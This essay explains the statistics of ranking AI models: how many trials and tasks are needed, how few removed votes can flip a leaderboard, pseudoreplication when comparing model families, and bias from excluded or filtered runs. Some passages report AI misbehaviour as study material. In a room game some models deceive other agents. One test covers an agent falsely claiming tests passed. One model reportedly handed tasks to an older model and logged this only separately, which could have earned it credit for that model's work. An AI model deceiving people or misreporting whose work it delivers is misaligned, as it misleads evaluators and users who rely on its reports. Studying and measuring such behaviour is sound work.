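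Fourteen models solved less than 1% of the AIME problems. For the reference ranking, each of them attempted every problem 4,096 times, or 245,760 trials per model. That was enough to order only seven of the 14, with success rates from 0.06% to 0.81%. Several of the others had almost identical scores, including three at 0.107%, 0.103% and 0.101%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the weakest models made 1,024 attempts at each question, or about 180,000 in all, and the seven in the ordered chain scored between 1.7% and 3.0%.

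The guarantee covers only the problems in the test, as in the simulation by Hariri and colleagues. Another 60 AIME problems might produce a different order.

A certified chain ranks its models with no overlapping intervals or doubtful ties, but it does not show where the omitted models belong. The experiment needed only seven models in a known order, so the omissions did not affect it. They would matter to a customer whose preferred model was missing, so a publisher using this method would need to report which models were left out and why.

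Knowing the correct order, van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. They showed the models the first part of a worked solution, which spread the scores out while mostly preserving their order. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the seven models about as well as five attempts without hints on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam.

The saving depends on hints helping all the models about equally. When the researchers instead hid random words throughout the solution, some model families benefited more than others on AIME, and the hinted ranking was no better than one from ordinary attempts. More hinted attempts would not correct this kind of error, so their method gives more weight to ordinary attempts as the number of trials grows.

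## Do published rankings have enough trials behind them?

People who publish leaderboards rarely state how many trials their rankings need, but anyone with the task-by-task results can calculate this number. Kotawala did so for two public leaderboards. Other researchers have tested rankings by resampling the tasks or removing some votes.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala's *resolution ratio* is the number of tasks in the bank divided by the number needed to detect the displayed gap. He calculates the number needed with the paired formula, using 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. For example, if a leaderboard shows a 2-point gap on 1,000 tasks, and detecting a true gap of that size between those two models would take 4,000 tasks, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of at least one means the bank is large enough to detect the gap at that power and false-positive rate.

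His five small open-weight models (two from Meta, two from Google and one from Mistral) came from version 1 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. He compared every pair on four tests, for a total of 40 comparisons. The models are well out of date, so the results are evidence about the leaderboard's methods, not about today's models.

Eleven of the 40 comparisons had too few trials: all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. The 23 comparisons with larger gaps all had enough. The closest pair was on Winogrande, a test of 1,267 pronoun puzzles. Mistral's model solved 121 puzzles that Llama-3-8B failed, and failed 120 that Llama-3-8B solved. Detecting a gap that small would take about 2.4 million puzzles.

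Kotawala also checked his formula on real data. For three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them.

He then turned to a later version of the leaderboard and the ten models with the highest scores on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions.

| Positions | Gap (points) | Questions on which the models disagree | Questions needed | Questions needed if subjects are sources |
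|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 364 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 360 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 52 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 2,947 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 2,888 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 594 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 2,427 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

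Four of the nine neighbouring pairs need more questions than MMLU-Pro has. The size of the gap is only a rough guide to which pairs these are. The gap between second and third is almost equal to the gap between fifth and sixth, but the gap between fifth and sixth takes seven times as many questions to detect because those two models disagree far more often.

The last column applies the design effect, treating the test's 14 subjects as sources, which raises the count to six of nine. The gap between fourth and fifth place is by far the largest in the table, but it comes mainly from a few subjects, so the change there is the most striking.

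With only fourteen sources, the count of six is uncertain. When Kotawala redrew the subjects at random, six pairs fell short in 55% of the draws and five in nearly all the rest. All nine fell short when he grouped the questions by difficulty instead, but that is weaker evidence because difficulty is not a source in the usual sense.

Kotawala's only check on newer models was small, comparing GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions. That was enough to rank two of the three neighbouring pairs, but not Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, even though they were 2.8 points apart.

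### What a ratio below one means

Two models with a ratio below one may still differ in ability, because the true gap may be quite different from the displayed one. The models in sixth and seventh place on MMLU-Pro scored 0.08 points apart, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 points in favour of one to 1.0 in favour of the other. If the true gap is near either end, detecting it would take tens of thousands of questions rather than 2.7 million.

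A low ratio does not invalidate a significant result. A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors, but the ratio reaches one only at 2.80, so a result that just reaches significance has a ratio of about a half. A ratio of one corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. On HellaSwag, a test of 10,042 questions about how a description continues, Google's Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 and a ratio of 0.50. The exact version of the test gave a p-value of 0.054, so even the significance was doubtful. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between eighth and ninth place has a p-value of 0.007 but a ratio of 0.92. Of the four pairs that have a ratio below one, three would fail an ordinary significance test.

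Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the ratio gives no information beyond the p-value. It is more useful for planning the next version of a test. A ratio of 0.25 means that detecting gaps of this size would take a bank four times as large.

### Many comparisons and continuous updating

A Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard multiplies the number of tasks needed by 2.11, which raises the number of comparisons that fall short from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala corrected for the nine neighbouring pairs and still found that four fell short. But a full ranking requires correcting for all 45 pairs, which multiplies the uncorrected requirement by 2.14. The models in fifth and sixth place would then need about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the test has, so arguably five pairs fall short.

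False positives are also a problem on leaderboards that keep growing. Each check for a significant difference after a new batch of results is another chance to find one by luck, so repeated checks raise the false-positive rate well above 5%. Kotawala therefore also used a test that limits the chance of *ever* finding a false difference to 5%, however often anyone checks. The test uses only the tasks on which two models disagree. It compares how well the results fit a range of uneven splits of those tasks between the models with how well they fit an even split, and finds a difference only when the uneven splits fit at least 20 times better on average.

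This protection roughly doubles the number of tasks needed. Under this stricter test, 14 of the 40 older comparisons and five of the nine on MMLU-Pro have too few tasks. The test makes the most sense for leaderboards that keep collecting tasks or votes. MMLU-Pro has a fixed set of questions, so a single test at the end is reasonable.

### Nine models in three groups

A ranking can be useful even when the data don't support every position in it. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from eight companies on situations in which an AI agent had made a mistake, such as leaking a password or claiming that tests had passed without running them. Each model received the record up to just before the mistake and wrote the next step, which three AI judges scored. The results cover 4,065 situations in 107 small benchmarks, most of which test for a single kind of mistake.

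To find out how firm the ranking was, the researchers redrew the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times by bootstrapping and ranked the models each time.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 2–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 2–5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 2–5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 2–5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 6–9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 6–9 |
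| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 6–9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 6–9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws. The data don't determine the order of the models in second to fifth place or of those in sixth to ninth, but the groups do not overlap.

The paired design made it possible to detect Claude Opus 4.8's 4.2-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 95% interval for the lead is 1.7 to 6.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.25 points. If the two scores had been unrelated, the standard error would have been about 3.4 points, and the lead would not have been significant.

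We can apply Kotawala's ratio here by counting benchmarks instead of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's lead has a ratio of about 1.4, so about 75 benchmarks would have been enough to detect a lead of that size. The evidence separating the two lower groups is weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol beat Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro by 3.7 points, a ratio of about 0.9. That gap is statistically significant by itself but probably would not be after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs.

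The intervals may also be a little too narrow, because several benchmarks test the same kind of mistake and redrawing them separately treats them as independent. Ranks from this kind of resampling can look too certain when models are nearly equal, so it would be unwise to rely on the finding that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not fifth.

The model ranked first overall did not lead on every kind of mistake. When an error message stated the correct fix, Kimi-K3 responded appropriately 57.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 27.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked fifth overall but led on eight of the 28 standard kinds of mistake.

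### Two votes out of 57,477

Some leaderboards rank models by people's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of users preferring model A to model B is

1/(1 + e^−(θA − θB))

where θA and θB are the models' scores. The fitted scores are the ones that make the actual votes most likely.

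Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They could not try every combination, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT's account of the research, *Study* (2026). Instead, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirmed every change of leader they report, but a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

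In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those two votes, users had preferred much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, to GPT-4-1106-preview. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If the scores imply that a model will win 95% of its contests with a weak opponent, a win is 0.05 more than expected and a loss is 0.95 less, so one loss offsets 19 wins. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested to MIT that some influential votes may have come from users who clicked the wrong answer or weren't paying attention.

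Other preference leaderboards were only slightly less fragile. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader on one for images, as did removing 18 of 10,501 on one for web development and 61 of 24,469 on one for search. MT-bench was much sturdier. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions made the difference. It also had only six models, so its leader may have had no close rival. The problem also occurs outside AI: removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

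### Why this is not sampling error

Sampling error is how much a result would vary if we collected another random set of votes. The removal test shows what happens when we take away the votes that matter most. Collecting more votes reduces sampling error, but it doesn't necessarily make a ranking harder to overturn by removing votes.

Suppose users prefer A to B in 502,000 of a million votes. A's lead of 4,000 votes is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But removing just over 4,000 of A's wins, or about 0.4% of the votes, would put B ahead. With four million votes and the same percentages, the lead would be eight standard errors, but removing just over 0.4% of the votes, all of them A's wins, would still reverse it.

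Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each dataset. The leader changed in 23 of the 100 runs on Chatbot Arena and in none on the other datasets. Removing 1% at random typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. Because this changed the leader in nearly a quarter of the runs, the original lead must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. The two-vote result is therefore mostly evidence that the top two models were practically tied, which an ordinary significance test would also have shown.

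The web development leaderboard better shows what the removal test adds to confidence intervals. One model was the sole leader even after allowing for those intervals, but removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, left it sharing first place.

The test singles out exactly the votes that hurt the runner-up. Chance would never do that, which is a possible objection to the test, though people might. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings. If careless or dishonest votes remain a constant share of the total, collecting more votes will not solve the problem, but better questions and more careful voters might.

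### Rankings that settle quickly

Other studies suggest that a fairly small test can put models in nearly the right order. *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 families of tasks, in which they had to choose the missing part of a molecule from its physical properties. The researchers drew smaller sets of families at random, 1,000 times for each size, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all 136.

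The *Spearman correlation* measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only 25 families, the average correlation was above 0.98 for both overall scores tested. One score measures how much a model benefits from having a molecule's correct properties instead of another molecule's. The other measures how often the model changes a correct answer appropriately when the properties change.

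Yet the 25-family rankings matched the full order exactly in only 59.9% of draws for the first score and 63.3% for the second. The formula for the correlation explains how both results can be true:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If two adjacent models swap places, d is 1 for each and 0 for the others. With seven models, the correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.964. If 60% of draws have the exact order and 40% have one such swap, the average is 0.986, almost exactly what Xie and colleagues found.

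Swapping neighboring models lowers the correlation even less when the ranking has more models. Suppose a ranking of 20 models swaps first and second, third and fourth, and so on down to 19th and 20th. No model is in its correct position, but the correlation is still 0.985.

With 100 families, the exact order stayed the same in 99.3% and 97.7% of draws. These percentages overstate how stable the order is, because each draw contained nearly three quarters of the families behind the full ranking. Scores from such a draw typically differ from the full scores about half as much as scores from 100 new families would differ from the true scores. Each family also involves many trials. The first score uses 11 kinds of input, each with correct and incorrect properties, so 25 families give about 550 answers per model.

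The order held up better when the models' scores were further apart. Xie and colleagues also ranked the models on each kind of property separately, again with 100 families. For infrared spectra, where scores ranged from 39% to 93%, the models kept their exact order in 97% of draws. For one form of hydrogen NMR data, they kept it in only 20%, although the average correlation was still 0.94. Four of the seven models scored between 35.5% and 38.4% on that data, about as well as random guessing.

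*Scorio.jl* (Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary, 2026), a paper on software for ranking models, reports similarly fast agreement in simulations. It compares rankings after one trial per question with a reference ranking after 64, using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Most methods started at about 0.97 and always identified the correct leader. The main exception was Elo, the chess rating system, which stayed near 0.59 because its results depend on the order in which it processes the contests.

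One trial per question can still add up to many trials, as in another of the paper's simulations, which used 500 per model. That simulation also gave each model a single underlying ability, whereas real models often have different strengths on different questions.

Real models were harder to rank. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. After one trial per problem, the best ranking methods agreed with the 80-trial order at a tau of 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the competition. That means roughly 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Pooling all 120 problems raised the best tau only to 0.87. These figures apply only to the problems in the test.

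Such a ranking may be good enough for a shortlist, where it hardly matters whether a model is seventh or eighth. It is much less useful for choosing between two models ranked next to each other. Someone who has run a small test only once also cannot tell whether it is one of the 60% that got the order right.

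## Do trials on a few models support a claim about a family or provider?

If three Claude models outscore three GPT models, the claim that Anthropic's models are better than OpenAI's could mean two things. It could be about those six models, or about Claude and GPT models in general, including ones nobody tested. More trials of each model make the first claim more certain. The broader claim still rests on a sample of three models from each family, however many trials each model gets.

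### Pseudoreplication

In 1984, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this problem *pseudoreplication*. He defined it as testing for an effect with repeated measurements that are not independent, or with no true repeats at all, as quoted in *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains that a researcher who takes blood from 20 rats in the morning and again in the afternoon has 40 blood samples but a sample size of only 20.

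Pseudoreplication is common even where the rules are clear. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined a random sample of experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the effects on their offspring. Only 22% of them repeated the treatment on the correct unit. Another 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

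A company's models are a little like the offspring in those experiments, because they share much of their training. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that when a study compares models to learn about models in general, the unit of analysis is the model, and counting each response as a separate participant is pseudoreplication. For a claim about the tested models alone, Lin recommends comparing them question by question, so that the conclusion depends on the number of questions.

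### Eight models and a death room

The deception game in *Four Bridges* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Four agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they can also vote for a room. An agent alone in a food room scores two points, two agents that share a food room score one each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. The one agent that knows which room is deadly can warn the others or keep quiet. It is told to maximize its score but is never told to deceive.

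Casey and colleagues ran the standard game 392 times, with four different models in each run. Each of the eight models held the secret in 49 runs and met each of the other seven equally often, so no model had an easier set of opponents. A run counted as deceptive if the agent holding the secret steered another agent towards the death room, lied about the rooms or its own knowledge, falsely offered to take the death room itself, or withheld the warning. Runs with both honest and deceptive behaviour counted as neither.

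The three judge models came from Google, Meta and Xiaomi, none of which had a model in the game. They labelled the messages without knowing which agent had the secret or which room was deadly, and their labels led to the same category (honest, deceptive or mixed) in 346 of the 392 runs. Three people also classified 24 of the runs and agreed with the automatic result 91% of the time on average.

| Model | Deceptive runs out of 49 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Letters |
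|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 100% | 93–100% | a |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 | 100% | 93–100% | a |
| Grok 4.6 | 49 | 100% | 93–100% | a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 90% | 78–96% | a, b |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 78% | 64–87% | b, c |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 59% | 45–72% | c, d |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 49% | 36–63% | d |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 6% | 2–17% | e |

Models that share a letter did not differ significantly. Fisher's exact test found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs, and all of these except GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Forty-nine runs per model were therefore enough for most claims about these particular models.

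Within the Claude and GPT families, five of the six pairs of models were distinguishable by how deceptive they were. Between the two families, six of the nine pairs were distinguishable, and in one of those six the GPT model was the more deceptive. Casey and colleagues conclude that deception seems specific to individual models rather than families.

Models from the same provider that have the same score can also react differently to a small change in the game. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both deceived in every standard run. When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell to 18%, but Claude Fable 5's remained high.

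### 294 runs or six models

Casey and colleagues report counts that can be used to compare the Claude and GPT families, though they do not test for a difference themselves. The three Claude models deceived in 127 of 147 runs (86%) and the three GPT models in 71 of 147 (48%). If all 294 runs were independent evidence about the two families, the 38-point gap would be about seven standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large far less than once in a billion evaluations.

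Taking models as the units gives a very different answer. Each family now supplies three numbers: 100%, 100% and 59% for Claude, and 90%, 49% and 6% for GPT. The averages are the same as before, but the standard error now depends on how much siblings differ. The standard deviation is 24 points among the Claude models and 42 among the GPT models, so the standard error of the gap is

√((24² + 42²)/3)

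or about 28 points. Dividing 38 by 28 gives a *t statistic* of about 1.4. With only six models, a t statistic has to exceed 2.78 to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96, because three models per family give such a rough estimate of the spread. The p-value is 0.24, and the 95% interval for the gap extends from 39 points in GPT's direction to beyond 100 points in Claude's. The result hardly changes if mixed runs count as deceptive, which gives a t statistic of about 1.5.

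The two calculations use the same runs but address different questions. The t-test concerns what would happen with other models from the same families. For that question, the 147 GPT runs give only as much information as about four independent runs, each on a different, randomly chosen GPT model.

More runs would not help much, for the same reason that repeated attempts at the same tasks reach a limit. The variance of a family's average is

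(σ² + v/n)/M

where M is the number of models, n the number of trials per model, σ² the variance of the true rates among siblings and v the average variance of a single trial. In this case v/n accounts for only about 2% of the variance. With ten runs per model instead of 49, the standard error of the gap would have been about 29 points instead of 28. With 4,900 runs per model and the same rates, the pooled calculation would put the gap at about 70 standard errors, and the t statistic would still be 1.4.

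### The limit with three models per family

The t-test assumes that the rates within each family roughly follow a bell curve, and three models are too few to check this. A *permutation test* avoids this assumption. It calculates how often randomly dividing the six models into two groups of three would produce a gap between the group averages at least as large as the observed gap.

There are 20 ways to choose which three models form the "Claude" group. Four of them give a gap of at least 38 points in either direction, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.20.

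Suppose instead that all three Claude models had deceived in every run and all three GPT models in none. As in Fisher's test for a perfect split between two models with three trials each, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10. With three models per family, this is the lowest two-sided p-value possible under this test, however many trials each model has. An evaluator who had predicted the direction in advance could use a one-sided test, for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.05.

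With four models per family, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and it occurs only when every model in one family scores higher than every model in the other. If even one pair is out of order, the p-value is normally at least 4/70, or 0.057.

Comparing families whose models vary this much requires testing many more models. If the true gap were 38 points and models within each family varied as much as they did in the game, an evaluator would need about 14 models from each family for 80% power.

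### Four Claude models and 2,820 trials

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested for a difference between one provider and the rest. They gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target protein, which was harmless in one, riskier in another and potentially usable as a weapon in the third. Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%.

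The odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Treating trials of the same request as related gave a 95% interval of 15 to 30 for this ratio. Treating trials of the same model as related gave an interval of 6 to 78, about three and a half times as wide on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios.

Even the wider interval excludes a ratio of one, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. However, Anthropic's 2,820 trials came from only four models, and three of those were successive versions of Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7). Lin warns that the usual methods for related trials can give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 20 groups. There were 19 here, and only four were Anthropic's.

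Successive versions may also be more alike than a random selection of a company's models. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, illustrates this problem with estimating the average height of people in a city. One researcher measures ten people from each of ten families, and another measures 100 people chosen at random. Relatives tend to be of similar height, so the first sample varies too little and its standard error is too small. Similarly, testing three versions of Opus can make Claude models in general look more uniform than they are.

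The refusals appear to share a cause. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which they attribute to a small set of standard replies. They think the effect comes from Anthropic's online service rather than from the individual models. If they are right, the four models are close to a single source of evidence, and testing a fifth through the same service would add little. The finding would still be useful as a claim about the service, and it could apply to any model behind the same filter for as long as Anthropic kept the filter unchanged.

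The odds ratio also compares Anthropic with the average of the others, not with each of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused most often. The study had only one European model, so the researchers did not try to estimate how much European models vary.

### What hierarchical models can add

Statistical methods called *mixed*, *multilevel* or *hierarchical* models analyze trials, tasks and AI models in a single calculation. They estimate some quantities separately, as *fixed effects*, and treat others as draws from a wider population, as *random effects*. Only the random effects support conclusions about cases outside the test.

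In most evaluations, the questions are the random effects. A guide from Tidyverse, a collection of software for the programming language R, uses this approach to compare Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results can extend to similar questions, but the models are fixed effects, so the conclusions cover only those three. With one model per provider, the data contain no information about how much a provider's models differ from one another.

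For a claim about families, the evaluator has to treat each AI model as a draw from its family. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a framework that can include families or developers as a level of this kind. It uses *partial pooling*, which moves each model's estimate towards the average of its group. In a simple version, the estimate is

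w × (the model's own score) + (1 − w) × (the family average)

with w = σ²/(σ² + v/n). Suppose a family averages 50% and its models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a new sibling scores 70% in ten trials, its estimate is about 63%. With 100 trials it is about 69%, because the model's own results now count for much more.

Partial pooling can make estimates for individual models more precise when trials are scarce. According to NIST, mixed models that fit the data well give estimates similar to those from simpler methods and use the data more efficiently, but they depend on more assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the grouping of results can produce apparent differences between models where none exist, and that hierarchical methods are still rare in AI evaluation.

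These methods still have to estimate σ, the spread among siblings, and two or three models give very little information about it. If rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the spread runs from about 0.5 to 32 times the estimate with two models, 0.5 to 6 times with three, and 0.76 to 1.46 times with 20. Lin suggests about 20 or more models for a stable estimate of the variance. With fewer than five, he advises treating the results as a description of the tested models.

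*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models, follows similar advice. Differences between the models accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in one measure of accuracy but 4% in another kind of rating. The paper calls these estimates "indicative rather than precise" and limits its conclusions to those six models.

Bayesian methods can produce an answer with even fewer models, because the evaluator supplies a *prior*, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. The less information the data contain, the more the answer depends on the prior. In one example, *HiBayES* uses a strong prior to compare one model's scores in only two domains, coding and reasoning. The prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the scores, 47% and 84%, were about 1.8 apart on that scale. Each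 domain had more than a thousand answers, so the prior hardly affected the scores themselves. The estimated spread between domains would still depend heavily on the prior, because only two domains provide evidence about it.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions openly so that others can criticize them. They suggest that experience with models from the same family or developer can help an evaluator choose a prior. That is reasonable for estimating one new model's score. But if the prior assumes that models in a family behave alike, a narrow interval for the family average is partly a result of that assumption, so the evaluator can't also use the interval as evidence that the models behave alike.

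### When the current models are the whole population

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a limited number of models, and customers choose from those, not from an infinite supply of possible ones. This is a good objection to treating a provider's models as a sample. If an evaluator tests every model on sale, there are no untested ones to generalize to.

Jordan accepts this reasoning in biology, writing that "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope." Repeated measurements of one mouse can be independent evidence about that mouse, though not about mice in general. Likewise, if we only want to compare the six Claude and GPT models in the game, the runs are the right units. The Claude models' average rate was 38 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 31 to 46 points. This is strong evidence that these three Claude models were more deceptive on average, in this game, than these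 three GPT models.

The narrower claim relies on an average that gives each model equal weight, which may not match how people use them. Suppose that 80% of Claude users chose Sonnet 5 and 80% of GPT users chose Sol, with the rest of each group split equally between that family's other two models. The average Claude user would then face a deception rate of 67% and the average GPT user 77%, which would reverse the order of the companies. The GPT family average of 48% is also no help to a customer who has already chosen GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a rate of 6%.

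The evaluator also has to test all or nearly all of the population. If each company sold five models and the evaluator tested three at random, the standard error of the gap would fall from 28 points to about 18, because only two fifths of the models would be untested. The t statistic would rise to about 2.2, still below 2.78. In practice, evaluators rarely choose models at random. Casey and colleagues, for example, chose models from three levels of capability in each family.

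Even testing every model from two companies wouldn't show why their models differ. If the claim is that Anthropic's approach to training makes models more deceptive than OpenAI's approach does, the training approach is the treatment, and only one company represents each treatment. Any other difference between the companies could therefore be responsible.

The population also changes quickly. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and Lin cites research that found large shifts in GPT-4's performance between its March and June 2023 versions. New versions can also differ from their predecessors in important ways. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues measured how well models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for the most dangerous. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions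 and was no better at catching dangerous requests.

Casey and colleagues collected their runs between 16 August and 20 October 2026. By early December, Gray Swan's tracker included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither of which was in the game. Applying the game's results to those models relies on the broader claim about families, and the evidence for that claim is three models from each family.

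## What if trials are excluded or models are run under different conditions?

More trials reduce random error but not *bias*, an error that pushes a score in the same direction every time. Suppose model B would succeed on 63% of tasks and model A on 60%, but a software fault cuts off some of B's answers and lowers its rate to 57%. With 100 trials each, B finishes ahead about 30% of the time, and A has a statistically significant lead only about one time in 15. With 10,000 trials each, A's lead will almost always be significant, even though B would score higher without the fault.

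### The model that a filter blocked

Missing runs do little harm when they are rare. *APIFlow-Bench*, the test of long chains of requests to online services, called for 44,365 runs of the 19 ranked models, and all but 22 finished without a technical error. At least 18 of the missing runs belonged to one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, but even if all 22 did, they would be less than 1% of that model's runs.

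Wan and colleagues also ran a twentieth model but left it unranked because a safety filter blocked 87.8% of its runs. It passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed, which is higher than the top-ranked model's 89.0% over the whole bank. But nobody knows how it would have done on the blocked runs. Its overall pass rate would have been about 11% (0.122 × 90.9%) if it had failed them all and about 99% if it had passed them all.

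If the model attempted the same 2,335 runs as the others, about 285 remained after filtering. Treating those runs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, but this margin doesn't account for the 88-point range that the filter leaves open.

The unranked model's 90.9% pass rate is hard to interpret, even as a result for only the allowed runs. The ranked models passed an average of 92.9% of single tasks but only 77.0% of chains, so the unranked model was slightly worse than average if the filter let through mostly single tasks, and much better if it let through mostly chains.

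### How exclusions can decide the order

Suppose two equally good models attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Each would pass 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but a filter blocks B on 40 of the hard tasks. The expected scores depend on how the evaluator treats the blocked runs:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run that produced an answer | 60% | 80% |
| Count only the tasks that both models answered | 80% | 80% |
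| Count blocked runs as failures | 60% | 48% |

Counting every answered run compares the models on different tasks, so it is a poor way to rank them. Using only the shared tasks is fair to both models, but the result covers only the kinds of task the filter allows. Counting blocked runs as failures measures what a customer would get from the service, including the filter. The evaluator has to choose one of these rules before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterward can pick the rule that makes a particular model win.

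According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work. The evaluators made one comparison using only the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and another that included both models' work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5.

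Sometimes refusals are the behaviour a test should measure. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that many bias tests discard refusals before scoring. If a model refuses more requests about one nationality than about another, discarding the refusals hides that difference.

### Exclusion rules and worst-case bounds

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers, technical errors and missing results as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same number of trials, and none can raise its score by skipping hard questions. However, a model also loses marks when the evaluator's equipment fails.

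*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counts runs that reach their limit on time, steps or length, usually as failures, but excludes runs lost to infrastructure faults. This is sensible, though faults may not strike at random. If long runs crash more often, excluding the crashed runs will remove more of the hard tasks.

Evaluators can show how much the exclusions might matter by publishing the numbers of attempted and counted trials for each model. If a model loses a share e of its trials and scores s on the rest, its rate over all the attempted trials lies between

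s(1 − e) and s(1 − e) + e

The width of this range is e, regardless of the number of trials. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so each model's score on the full bank could lie anywhere within a 4.6-point range. If two models each lose 10% of their trials, the overall share lost in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, their counted scores must be more than 11 points apart to guarantee that the missing trials could not reverse the order. The gap must be larger still to allow for sampling error.

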